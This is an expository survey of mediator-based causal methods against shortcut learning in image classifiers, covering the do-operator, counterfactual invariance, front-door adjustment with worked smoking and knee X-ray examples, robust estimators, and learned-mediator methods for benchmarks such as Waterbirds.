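# Mediator-based causal methods against shortcut learning under unobserved confounding: assumptions and failures

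## Shortcuts, hidden confounders and mediators

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model predicts from a feature that goes with the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them can fail on a photo of a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), the standard account of the problem, describes a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

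Such correlations often come from a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated without either causing the other. Confounders are often unmeasured, and mediator-based methods try to work without measuring them. These methods route the prediction through a mediator, which Zapzalka and Makar (2026), in *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information*, define as an intermediate variable on the causal path between input and label. Below, X is the input, Y the label, M the mediator, V the shortcut feature and U the unobserved confounder.

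Ordinary testing does not catch a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of its image and every moon in one of the other two corners. A network can solve this task by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location, and all three rules pass a test on new images from the same source. The researchers found that the network had learned to use location only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

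A model may rely on a shortcut even when the input also contains a more predictive feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) from availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). On synthetic data, linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to bias a model towards the more available, less predictive feature.

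Shortcuts can also be invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset, so that JPEG settings correlated with class, and trained networks at increasing strengths of that correlation. The stronger the correlation, the more the compression traces influenced the networks' predictions, and at high strengths accuracy on the unaltered test images dropped. Such shortcuts are much of the reason to use mediators, because a list of features to ignore will omit the ones nobody has noticed, whereas a domain expert can often say what should matter.

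### Waterbirds and knees

Waterbirds is a benchmark of composite photographs made by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so V is the background, and a natural choice for M is the bird cut out from its surroundings. In *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested a standard classifier. It scored 97.3% on new images with the training pairing and 52.0% when the pairing changed, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

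The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In the 2024 workshop version of their paper, Zapzalka and Makar took 4,982 images of single knees and added a black box to some of them to imitate a metal token, so that the box was correlated with a diagnosis of osteoarthritis. V is the box, and M is a set of 16 measurements of the joint space, the gap between the bones, which narrows with the disease.

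The box is artificial, but knee X-rays also contain real shortcuts. Dartmouth Health describes models trained on images from the same Initiative that could "predict" whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Presumably the models used something else in the images that correlated with diet.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no directed cycles. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from X to Y is a non-causal path that begins with an arrow into X. In the simplest example, X ← U → Y, U causes both X and Y, so they vary together although neither affects the other.

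The graph distinguishes P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, from P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y if somebody set X to x in every case. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that setting X removes the arrows into X and changes nothing else in the system, an operation that Judea Pearl, who introduced the do-operator, calls surgery. Removing those arrows closes every back-door path from X.

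*Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) illustrates the difference with kidney stones. Doctors gave treatment A mostly to patients with large stones, which are more severe, so A looked worse overall than treatment B. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let half the patients have large stones, and let doctors give A to 80% of those patients and to 20% of the rest, with B for everyone else. Say A cures 90% of small stones and 70% of large ones, and B cures 85% and 60%. A is better for both kinds of stone, yet 74% of the patients on A recover against 80% of those on B. The remedy is to average over stone size, U, as it occurs in the whole population:

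P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σᵤ P(Y | X = x, U = u) P(U = u)

This is back-door adjustment. It gives 80% for A and 72.5% for B, which puts the treatments in the right order.

If stone size had not been recorded, we would have only the overall recovery rates, 74% against 80%. Those rates fit equally well with a model in which stone size has no effect on recovery and B is the better treatment. *Do-calculus enables estimation of causal effects in partially observed biomolecular pathways* defines a causal quantity as identified only if all models with the same graph and observed distribution give the same value for it. These two models give different values, so the treatment effect is not identified, and adding more patients without recorded stone sizes would not change that.

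In image data, confounders are usually unobserved. *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (2021) lists background, brightness and viewpoint among them. It describes their distribution, which back-door adjustment requires, as infeasible to identify during training.

### When the input leads to the label

An annotator looks at a photograph and types "waterbird". The image is the cause and the label the effect, so prediction runs in the causal direction:

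X → M → Y, with X ← U → Y

M is what the annotator relies on, such as the bird's shape. Mao and colleagues analyse this direction, starting from a graph without M. Their U is a "concept vector" of underlying features, such as flippers and wings, that shape the image and inform the annotator's idea of a waterbird. Backgrounds and other nuisances affect only the image, and how they combine with the bird in an image may differ between the training environment and a later one.

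They prove that P(Y | X) does not carry over to the new environment, because given the image, the environment still provides information about U, which affects the label. P(Y | do(X)) does carry over, because setting the image removes all the arrows into it, including the one from the environment. So the target in the causal direction is the causal effect of the input. Images and labels alone do not identify this effect, for the same reason as in the kidney stone example, so some further assumption is needed, and a mediator is one candidate.

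How much confounding an annotator introduces is debatable. An annotator who sees only the pixels has no separate access to the concept, so the arrow from U to Y disappears and P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)). A network could still learn to rely on the background because the training set has too few waterbirds on land to show that the background is irrelevant. Estimating the causal effect deals with hidden common causes but does not by itself make up for missing examples.

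### When the label leads to the input

A disease works the other way round. Osteoarthritis narrows the joint, and the narrowed joint shows on the X-ray:

Y → M → X, with Y ← U → V → X

This is the anti-causal direction, since the model predicts a cause from its effect. In Zapzalka and Makar's example of the hidden confounder, patients with advanced osteoarthritis are more likely to receive care in a nursing facility with lower-quality X-rays, while healthier patients go to large hospitals with better machines. This is confounding only if something like frailty leads both to knee osteoarthritis and to care in the nursing facility. If the arthritis itself sends patients there, image quality is an effect of Y, and part of the disease's influence on the image bypasses the joint.

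The causal effect of the input is useless as a target here. Retouching an X-ray does not change the knee, so P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y) for every image. A diagnosis therefore has to rely on association. But the image is associated with Y through both the joint and the marker, and the best predictor for the training data uses both associations.

In another invented example, half the knees are arthritic, and the box appears on 90% of arthritic knees and 10% of healthy ones. In this graph M and V are independent given Y, so their likelihood ratios multiply, and a box raises the odds of arthritis ninefold. If a knee's joint space favours "healthy" by 3 to 1 and the image has a box, the optimal predictor for the training data gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of arthritis. At a hospital that puts the box on 10% of arthritic knees and 90% of healthy ones, the correct odds for the same image are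 27 to 1 against arthritis.

Zapzalka and Makar describe the possible test distributions by a product of four factors:

P(X | M, V) P(M | Y) P(Y) P(V | Y)

Only the last factor, the link between shortcut and label, may change from place to place, so a robust predictor should not use it.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this requirement into a definition. Write X(v) for the input that would have arisen had V been v, with all else left as it was. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to V if

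f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) almost everywhere, for all values v and v′ of V

where "almost everywhere" permits exceptions of total probability zero. For the knees, f must return the same output for the same knee with and without the box. Zapzalka and Makar ask for this with respect to every shortcut at once, including the unknown ones.

Veitch and colleagues consider target distributions that keep the causal graph and P(Y) and differ from the training data only in the confounding or in the selection of cases into the sample. They prove that, in the anti-causal direction, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training is also the best invariant predictor in the target. In the causal direction with confounding, their proof also requires the association between V and Y to be purely spurious, meaning that the part of the input that V does not influence would be enough to predict Y if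 the non-causal link were gone. The effects of that part and of U on Y must also be additive.

Invariance can also reduce accuracy. One of their examples is predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, with the review's sentiment as V. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful. An invariant predictor cannot use that information, even if it would have been useful everywhere.

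Nobody can check counterfactual invariance on ordinary data. Each patient has an X-ray either with the token or without it, so there is no second image on which to run f. The two benchmarks are exceptions, because whoever pasted in the box or the background can also make the other version. For a real archive, one would have to edit the images, and the edits would have to reproduce everything that a change in V would have done to them.

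If V is recorded, ordinary data reveal some consequences of invariance. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant f(X) must be independent of V given Y in the anti-causal direction, and unconditionally independent of V in the causal direction with confounding and no selection. Training penalties can enforce either condition. But both conditions are necessary, not sufficient, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how far they fall short of guaranteeing invariance.

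An example from Fawkes and Evans uses only the shortcut V and a yes-or-no outcome, which can stand for a prediction. Suppose the prediction is "yes" half the time, whether or not the shortcut is present. The prediction could be set by a coin toss that ignores V, or by a coin toss that determines whether V is copied or reversed. Both mechanisms produce the same observed data, in which the prediction is independent of V. Yet changing V would never alter the prediction under the first mechanism and would always alter it under the second, and mixtures of the two can give any probability of change in between. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independences puts any bound on how often a prediction would stay the same if V changed.

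They also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use no variables V influences, directly or indirectly. V influences the raw image, so in a typical model the only invariant functions of the image are constant, which makes them useless for prediction. Mediator methods avoid this problem by assuming an atypical model in which V does not influence M, directly or indirectly, and M can still be determined from the image without error.

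### What the mediator has to do

In the causal direction, front-door adjustment requires three assumptions. M must carry the whole effect of X on Y (full mediation), U may affect M only through X, and the data must contain the combinations of X and M that the calculation needs (positivity). Front-door adjustment can then calculate the effect of X on Y by combining the effect of X on M with the effect of M on Y, both of which the data identify. For waterbirds, full mediation means that annotators label the image by the bird alone. If an annotator also looks at the water when the bird is blurred, X affects Y through a path that bypasses M, and the estimate is biased.

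In the anti-causal direction, the mediator M must carry the whole effect of the label Y on the image X, and V must not influence M. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021) sets a similar condition for medical X-rays, where the machine's specifications may affect the mediator only through the disease. Zapzalka and Makar also assume recoverability, meaning that some function computes M exactly from X. They prove that, under these conditions, E[Y | M], the expected label given the mediator, is the best counterfactually invariant predictor, and that a model can reproduce it from the image alone.

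An incomplete mediator is less harmful here than in the causal direction. Osteoarthritis also produces bony spurs, which are visible on an X-ray but not reflected in joint-space widths. A predictor based on the widths therefore loses some accuracy, but it stays invariant to the box as long as the box does not affect the widths and the model recovers them exactly.

The causal direction depends on how the labels were produced, and neither example is clear-cut. Mao and colleagues treat the waterbird label as an annotator's response to the image, while Zapzalka and Makar treat the type of bird as a cause of the image. The way the benchmark was built favours Zapzalka and Makar, since the species was known before the bird was pasted onto a background. In the knee example, the disease precedes the X-ray, but the recorded label is a Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which a reader assigns by looking at the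 X-ray. If Y means the disease, the data are anti-causal and X has no effect on Y. If Y means the grade, the image comes first, so the front-door formula at least has an effect to estimate.

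## How front-door adjustment works

Front-door adjustment is for the causal direction (X → M → Y, with X ← U → Y). Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, introduced it as a way to compute P(Y | do(X = x)) without measuring U. In his example, smoking (X) affects lung cancer (Y) through tar in the lungs (M), and an unobserved genotype (U) causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine.

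### The premises

Pearl's criterion depends on which paths in the graph are open, meaning they can carry association. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider, which means that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider already blocks the path, and holding it or one of its effects fixed removes that block. For example, a dead battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. Even if the two faults are unrelated in general, a full tank is evidence of a dead battery among cars that will not start.

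The criterion has three premises:

- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y (full mediation). Smoking causes cancer only through tar.
- There is no open back-door path from X to M. Nothing that makes people smoke also gives them tar by another route.
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y. Among people who smoke equally, those with more tar do not differ in other causes of cancer.

The graph X → M → Y with X ← U → Y satisfies all three premises. The only back-door path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M, which the collider Y blocks. The only back-door path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, which conditioning on X blocks. An arrow from U to M would violate both back-door premises.

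The calculation also needs positivity, which means that every value of M must occur with every value of X. For a yes-or-no treatment, Huber (2024) writes this in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* as 0 < P(X = 1 | M = m) < 1 for every m. Some smokers must have clean lungs, and some non-smokers must have tar in theirs. Otherwise the data cannot separate the effect of tar from the effects of whatever else goes with smoking.

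The arrows must also point the right way, and it may be impossible to tell from the data whether they do. In Huber's example, education, skills and earnings show the same pattern of dependence and independence whether education affects earnings only through skills or earnings affect education only through skills. In the reversed chain, Y → M → X, the arrow from M to X is an open back-door path from X to M, so the criterion fails. With no confounder, the front-door formula would then return the ordinary association P(Y | X), although X has no effect on Y. Applying the formula to knee X-rays carries this risk when Y means the disease.

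### Deriving the formula

Pearl's derivation uses his do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. The graph determines when each rule applies. Below, P(y | do(x)) is short for P(Y = y | do(X = x)).

1. Split the effect by the value of M: P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m). This is ordinary probability and needs no premise.
2. Replace P(m | do(x)) with P(m | x). There is no open back-door path from X to M, so the whole association between them is causal.
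3. Replace P(y | do(x), m) with P(y | do(x), do(m)). X blocks every back-door path from M to Y, so once X is fixed, observing a value of M and setting it have the same implications for Y.
4. Delete do(x) from that term, which leaves P(y | do(m)). By full mediation, X can affect Y only through M, and M is now fixed.
5. Compute P(y | do(m)) by back-door adjustment, treating X as the confounder of M and Y: P(y | do(m)) = Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′). X blocks the back-door paths from M to Y, as this step requires. Setting M must also leave X unchanged, and it does, because an effect of M on X would be an open back-door path from X to M.

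Together these steps give the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Here x is the value whose effect we want, and x′ ranges over all values of X, each weighted by how common it is. Positivity ensures that the data contain cases for estimating every P(y | m, x′).

U does not appear in the formula because averaging over X gives the same result as averaging over U. Under the premises, P(y | m, x′) equals Σᵤ P(y | m, u) P(u | x′). Averaging this over x′ turns P(u | x′) into P(u), the distribution of U in the whole population. The result is the same average that back-door adjustment would give if U were observed.

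### A worked example

Suppose that half the population carries the genotype (U = 1), and that 80% of carriers smoke but only 20% of non-carriers. Tar builds up in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. The probability of cancer is 0.1 + 0.4M + 0.4U. (These numbers are invented and far too high for real cancer.)

Of the smokers, 80% are carriers, so their cancer rate is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.78. For non-smokers it is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22. The observed difference is 0.56.

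If everybody smoked, half of the smokers would be carriers, and the rate would be 0.1 + 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.66. If nobody smoked, the rate would be 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.34. The true effect is therefore 0.32, and the other 0.24 of the observed difference comes from the genotype.

A researcher who has not measured the genotype can still calculate the cancer rate for each combination of tar and smoking:

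| | Smokers (X = 1) | Non-smokers (X = 0) | Average over X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar (M = 1) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| No tar (M = 0) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Smokers and non-smokers each make up half the population, so the last column weights them equally. It gives the cancer rates if everybody had tar and if nobody did. The formula then weights these two rates by how common tar is with and without smoking:

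P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.34

The difference is 0.32, which is the true effect. Smoking raises the probability of tar by 0.8, tar raises the probability of cancer by 0.4, and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Pearl notes that in linear models the formula always reduces to a product of two regression coefficients.

The average over X is necessary because people with tar are mostly smokers and therefore mostly carriers. Directly comparing people with and without tar gives a difference of 0.796 − 0.204 = 0.592, while the effect of tar is 0.40.

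The example also shows why positivity can be a practical problem. A sample of 1,000 people would contain about 50 smokers without tar and 50 non-smokers with it, and the whole correction relies on those 100 people. If tar built up in 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, each group would contain only about five people. The estimate therefore becomes very noisy when the mediator follows the input very closely, and impossible to calculate when it follows the input perfectly.

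### When a path bypasses the mediator

The same table could also arise if the genotype had no effect on cancer but smoking had a direct effect besides the one through tar, so that the probability of cancer was 0.18 + 0.4M + 0.24X. Every other observable frequency would be the same too. The true effect of smoking would then be the full 0.56, but the front-door formula would still give 0.32. We cannot distinguish these two cases using data on X, M and Y, so the choice between 0.32 and 0.56 depends entirely on whether we believe in full mediation.

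The 0.32 still means something in the second world, since it is the part of the effect that goes through tar. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, made this precise. They define the population intervention indirect effect as

E[Y] − E[Y(X, M(x\*))]

where M(x\*) is the value M would have had if X had been x\*, and Y(X, M(x\*)) is the outcome if each person kept their own X but had that value of M. With x\* = 0, it measures how much cancer would disappear if smokers went on smoking but had only as much tar as they would have had as non-smokers. The front-door formula supplies the second term, with or without a direct path. In both worlds the answer is 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16, because half the population smokes and the change would lower a smoker's risk by 0.32.

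This generalisation replaces full mediation with another strong assumption, that the outcome a person would have under one value of X is independent of the mediator the same person would have under another. No experiment could check this, because nobody can both smoke and not smoke. M must still be free of unmeasured confounding with X and with Y.

Fulcher and colleagues applied the method to 4,102 women in a maternal health programme in Zanzibar. An app classified each woman as high risk or not (X) and recommended an amount to save for the delivery (M). The outcome (Y) was how much she and her family had saved by then. The programme had not recorded most of the socio-economic factors that could affect both risk and savings. But the app calculated the recommendation from the woman's risk category and her distance to a suitable health facility, so a hidden cause of M was unlikely once the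 researchers had adjusted for district.

Fulcher and colleagues estimated by maximum likelihood that the higher recommendations for high-risk women raised average savings by $0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from $0.15 to $0.30. An estimator that depends less on the models being correct gave $0.14, with an interval from −$0.03 to $0.32. They concluded that there was an effect, but the second interval includes zero, so the evidence seems weak.

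For shortcut learning, the indirect effect may be the more useful target. If annotators sometimes base their labels on the water, the front-door formula gives the wrong total effect of the image, but it estimates the effect through the bird, which is arguably all a robust classifier should learn. The background still contributes to the inner average, but by the same amount for every image with the same M. This works only if M contains the bird and nothing of the background.

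### Weaker graphical conditions

Pearl's premises are sufficient for the formula, but Wu and Robeva (2026) prove in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* that only full mediation is necessary. If a directed path from X to Y bypasses M, the formula is wrong for some distribution that fits the graph. They keep the premise that no open back-door path leads from X to M, and replace the other two with the requirement that, with M held fixed, no open path from X to Y begins with an arrow out of X.

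The difference matters when M consists of several variables. For example, an annotator might judge a bird by its bill and its feet, and tiredness might affect both judgements. A back-door path then runs from the judgement of the bill, through tiredness and the judgement of the feet, to the label. Holding the image fixed does not block this path, so Pearl's third premise fails if we apply it to each judgement separately. But the formula is still correct if M includes both judgements, and Wu and Robeva's criterion allows this case.

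They also show that the formula can report an effect where none exists. Let X and Y be independent fair coins, and let M be a random pick from the four values 0, 1, X and Y. X has no effect on Y, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) is 1/2, but the formula gives 8/15. The error arises because M is an effect of both X and the label Y, so conditioning on M creates an association between them. Their condition excludes such graphs and is necessary. The premise about back-door paths from X to M is not always necessary, and finding a criterion that is both necessary and sufficient remains an open problem.

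Mao and Little (2025), in *Front-Door Reducibility*, instead simplify graphs by merging variables into groups that serve as X, M and Y. When checking one mediator for back-door paths to Y, they hold the other mediators fixed as well as X, so the tired annotator example passes their test too. In their opening example, the general algorithm for identifying causal effects returns an expression with seven factors and seven variables to integrate over. After merging, the ordinary front-door formula with three factors is enough. Their search algorithm finds a suitable grouping whenever one exists, but the number of groupings it may have to try grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

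However, if merging turns the cause into a group of two variables, the formula gives the effect of setting both, which may differ from the effect of setting X alone. Mao and Little also show graphs in which no grouping works but other formulas can identify the effect.

Neither paper makes it much easier to find a mediator for a shortcut problem. With one input, one mediator that responds to it, and one label, Wu and Robeva's conditions reduce to Pearl's. The gains come from measuring more variables and knowing how they are connected.

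### Estimation with machine learning

To apply the front-door formula, an analyst has to estimate how M depends on X, how common each value of X is, and how Y depends on M and X. If other causes of these variables are recorded, all three quantities also depend on them. Flexible machine-learning models can fit such relationships without assuming a simple form, but their estimates tend to converge slowly. The error of a simple average shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. If a model's error shrinks like n^(−1/4), the same reduction takes 10,000 times as much. Plugging such estimates directly into the front-door formula can make the final estimate converge slowly too.

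Fulcher and colleagues derived an estimator that adds correction terms based on the errors of the fitted models. It is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the true value if either the model of M is correct or the models of X and Y both are. In simulated samples of 1,000 cases where the model of M had the wrong form, 95% confidence intervals from maximum likelihood contained the true value 12% of the time, compared with 95% for the doubly robust estimator.

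The correction also helps when components converge slowly, because their errors affect the result mainly through products. Two errors of order n^(−1/4) have a product of order n^(−1/2). Fulcher and colleagues pointed out that components converging faster than n^(−1/4) would in principle be enough, but they used simple parametric models.

Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, worked out estimators for machine-learning components. The earlier estimator needs the probability density of the mediator, which is hard to estimate when M has many dimensions. Guo and colleagues need only a ratio of densities, which they rewrite with Bayes' theorem:

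P(m | x) / P(m | x′) = [P(x | m) / P(x′ | m)] × [P(x′) / P(x)]

An ordinary classifier that predicts the treatment from the mediators can estimate the first factor on the right. Some of their estimators also adjust the fitted components before putting them into the formula, which can keep an estimated probability from exceeding 1.

*Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (Jung, 2025) extends this approach to effects that differ between people. One of its two methods constructs an artificial outcome for each person. If the components are correct, the average of this outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics equals the effect of X for them, so an ordinary regression can estimate it. Components that converge at the rate n^(−1/4) can again be good enough if the analyst fits them on separate data and no combination of X and M is too rare. Jung warns that this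 does not make a badly wrong component harmless.

These estimators do not carry over directly to images. Guo and colleagues and Jung assume a binary treatment, and Fulcher and colleagues also use one, though they say several categories would work. Their corrections divide by the probability of a given treatment, which makes sense for "smoker" but not for a photograph that occurs once in the dataset. Methods for images have to approximate the average over x′ in some other way. Double robustness protects only against errors in fitting the models, so none of these estimators can correct for a wrong graph.

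### Why qualifying mediators are rare

Huber says front-door adjustment is rarely applied in empirical research and is "virtually absent in social sciences". Even the smoking example has problems, some of which Huber takes from a 2020 paper by the economist Guido Imbens. Genes that affect smoking and cancer might also affect how readily a person's lungs accumulate tar. A hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer. Smoking may also cause cancer in ways that do not involve tar.

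The premises are hard to satisfy together. Including more variables in M makes it more likely to capture the whole effect of X, but a hidden cause might influence any of them, so a narrow, mechanical mediator is easier to defend against confounding. Positivity also requires M to vary for reasons other than X, and those reasons must be unrelated to Y except through M.

In Jung's real-world application, X is a US state's adoption of a primary seat-belt law, which lets police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. M is seat-belt use, and Y is whether a vehicle occupant dies. Seat-belt use is an obvious mediator, but extra traffic stops might also catch drunk drivers, which would save lives by another route. Where people care more about road safety, states may be more likely to pass the law, and people may be more likely to wear belts even without it.

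If the researcher measures common causes of X, M and Y, the premises only need to hold among cases that are alike in those causes. Huber considers this version more plausible, and Jung relies on it. But it brings back some of the work the method was supposed to avoid, because the researcher has to list and measure the confounders of the mediator, though not those of X and Y.

Opinions differ on how useful front-door adjustment is in practice. Guo and colleagues cite several applied studies as a sign that the method can give reliable estimates where researchers expect hidden confounding. Mao and Little think its reputation for narrowness is partly undeserved, but they also cite an economics case study by Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), which found that the method depends on strong assumptions and high-quality mediators. Pearl says that researchers usually cannot test the causal assumptions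 in a graph with observational data. Guo and colleagues say the same of the front-door assumptions, unless the researcher has a suitable extra variable.

Front-door adjustment is probably most convincing when a known rule sets the mediator, as the app did in Zanzibar. Fulcher and colleagues suggest recommender systems as another example, because the researcher often knows or controls how the system chooses its recommendations. A neural network that computes M from an image is also a known rule, so M has no hidden causes. But if the image alone determines M, M never varies for a given image, and positivity fails.

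## Mediators learned from the input alone

Front-door adjustment needs data on the mediator, but most image datasets contain only images and labels. Two methods from 2022 therefore use a neural network to compute the mediator from the image. Mao and colleagues use a network's internal representation of the image. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (*Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*) use the content that remains when a style-transfer model changes the image's style.

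Researchers still build classifiers this way. *CausalFSFG* (2025) uses the approach to learn the differences between similar categories from a few examples. *Prototype-Enhanced Multi-View Learning for Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification* (2026) applies it to scans in which device settings and the operator's technique may affect both the image and the diagnosis.

### Why images and labels are not enough

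Mao and colleagues want to predict with P(Y | do(X)) because it stays the same in a new environment. Writing out both quantities shows why:

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

A new environment changes how images arise, but not the distribution of underlying concepts, P(u), or how annotators label images, P(y | x, u), so P(y | do(x)) stays the same. The distribution of concepts given an image, P(u | x), does depend on how images arise, so P(y | x) can change.

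In an invented example, annotators label birds using both a photo and the photographer's field notes. One kind of photo shows a blurred bird over water. In the training data 90% of these birds are waterbirds, and in a new environment 30% are. The notes let the annotators label them all correctly, so P(y | x) falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If the annotators instead received such a photo with the notes for a random bird, and half of all birds were waterbirds, they would write "waterbird" half the time in both environments. The causal effect is stable, but 0.5 is not the right probability for predicting the label in either one. The causal effect is a good substitute for that probability only when the image itself largely determines the label.

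The graph allows P(Y | X) to differ between environments but does not require it, so the paper's proposition that it does differ is slightly too strong. If U does not affect the label except through the image, P(Y | X) also stays the same across environments.

Mao and colleagues also state without proof that images and labels do not identify P(Y | do(X)). Two simple models prove it by producing the same data but different values of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Let the binary variable X be 1 if a photo shows a waterbird, and Y be 1 if the photo is labeled as a waterbird. Suppose that X and Y always agree and that each is 1 with probability 1/2. In one model, annotators label the photo by looking at it, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1. In the other, they copy the label from field notes without looking at the photo, so swapping the photo doesn't change the label and the probability is 1/2.

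Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, cite a result of Pearl's on how far apart such models can be:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

For the two models above, the bounds are 1/2 and 1, and each model attains one of them. For real photographs the bounds are nearly useless, because any particular photograph has a probability close to zero, which puts the bounds at about 0 and about 1.

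*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) showed that even an arbitrarily expressive neural network cannot predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) makes practical use of this result by varying one weight in the training of an image generator, which changes the generator's predictions about interventions but hardly changes its fit to the observed images.

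The same difficulty affects the choice of mediator. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, consider coloured digits whose label agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time and with its colour 85% of the time. Shape may determine the label, with some noise, and colour then follows the label at a rate that varies between environments. Alternatively, colour may determine the label, and shape then follows the label. Both processes can produce the same pooled data, but a model should rely on shape in the first case and colour in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that such a rival process exists for essentially any dataset with a spurious feature.

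They built both datasets and tested models where the unreliable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Shape determines the label | Colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments from the data | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM, which had extra information, did well on both. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, add that invariance alone is not enough to identify hidden causal variables either, so such methods need further constraints. A method that has only images and labels needs another source of information about which features matter, such as the design of the network.

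### Three assumptions and a theorem

Mao and colleagues split the image X into causal factors Z and spurious factors W. W contains low-level signals, such as patches of blue water or the texture of feathers, and would include the shortcut V. Z contains what annotators use, such as the shape of a waterbird. R is the network's representation of the image. The method needs three assumptions:

- **Decomposition.** X = (Z, W), and W affects the label only through Z. Hidden causes may link W with Y, but Z is "a direct function of W", so they do not affect Z separately.
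- **Sufficient representation.** Images with different Z always get different R, so R loses nothing about the causal factors.
- **Selective prediction.** The final network takes two inputs, the representation r of an image x = (z, w) and a second image x′ = (z′, w′). Its output equals P(y | z, w′), the true labelling probability for the causal factors of x and the spurious factors of x′.

Sufficient representation is easy to satisfy, since even an exact copy of the image would do. R can therefore include the background, and the method relies entirely on selective prediction to ignore it.

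Under these assumptions, the theorem gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵣ P̂(r | x) Σₓ′ P̂(y | r, x′) P(x′)

where P̂ marks the output of a neural network. The proof has six steps:

1. P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(z, w)), because setting the image means setting both of its parts.
2. This equals P(y | do(z)). W affects Y only through Z, so once Z is set, setting W makes no difference.
3. This equals Σ_w′ P(y | z, w′) P(w′), by back-door adjustment. All back-door paths from Z to Y run through W, so conditioning on W blocks them.
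4. This equals the sum of P(y | z, w′) P(z′, w′) over all pairs (z′, w′). The new variable z′ does not appear in the first factor, so summing over it changes nothing.
5. A pair (z′, w′) is an image x′, and selective prediction allows the network's output P̂(y | r, x′) to replace P(y | z, w′).
6. The result is the same for every r that the encoder might produce from x, so averaging over r leaves it unchanged.

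The formula looks like front-door adjustment with R as the mediator, but Mao and colleagues note that R is "not exactly a mediator", because it stands in for both X and Z. In the proof, Z is the mediator and W is its cause, and the network has to extract both from images.

### Training and prediction

Mao and colleagues first obtain R from a pretrained network or from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a noisy code and learns to reconstruct the image from that code. They then train a small network to predict the label from R and a second image x′.

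The small network receives x′ only as a bag of patches, an unordered collection of small pieces. This destroys the overall shape of the bird but keeps its colours and textures. For most datasets the patches go through three random convolution layers, which act as simple local filters. The network joins the result to R and feeds both into two fully connected layers.

To classify a new image, the procedure draws 10 representations of it and pairs each with 256 images from the whole training set. It then averages the 2,560 predictions and picks the most probable class.

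The paper gives two accounts of where x′ comes from during training. The printed algorithm draws it at random from the same class as x, but the section on network design says x′ and R come from the same image. Either way, training does not include the mixed-class pairs that the formula averages over at prediction time.

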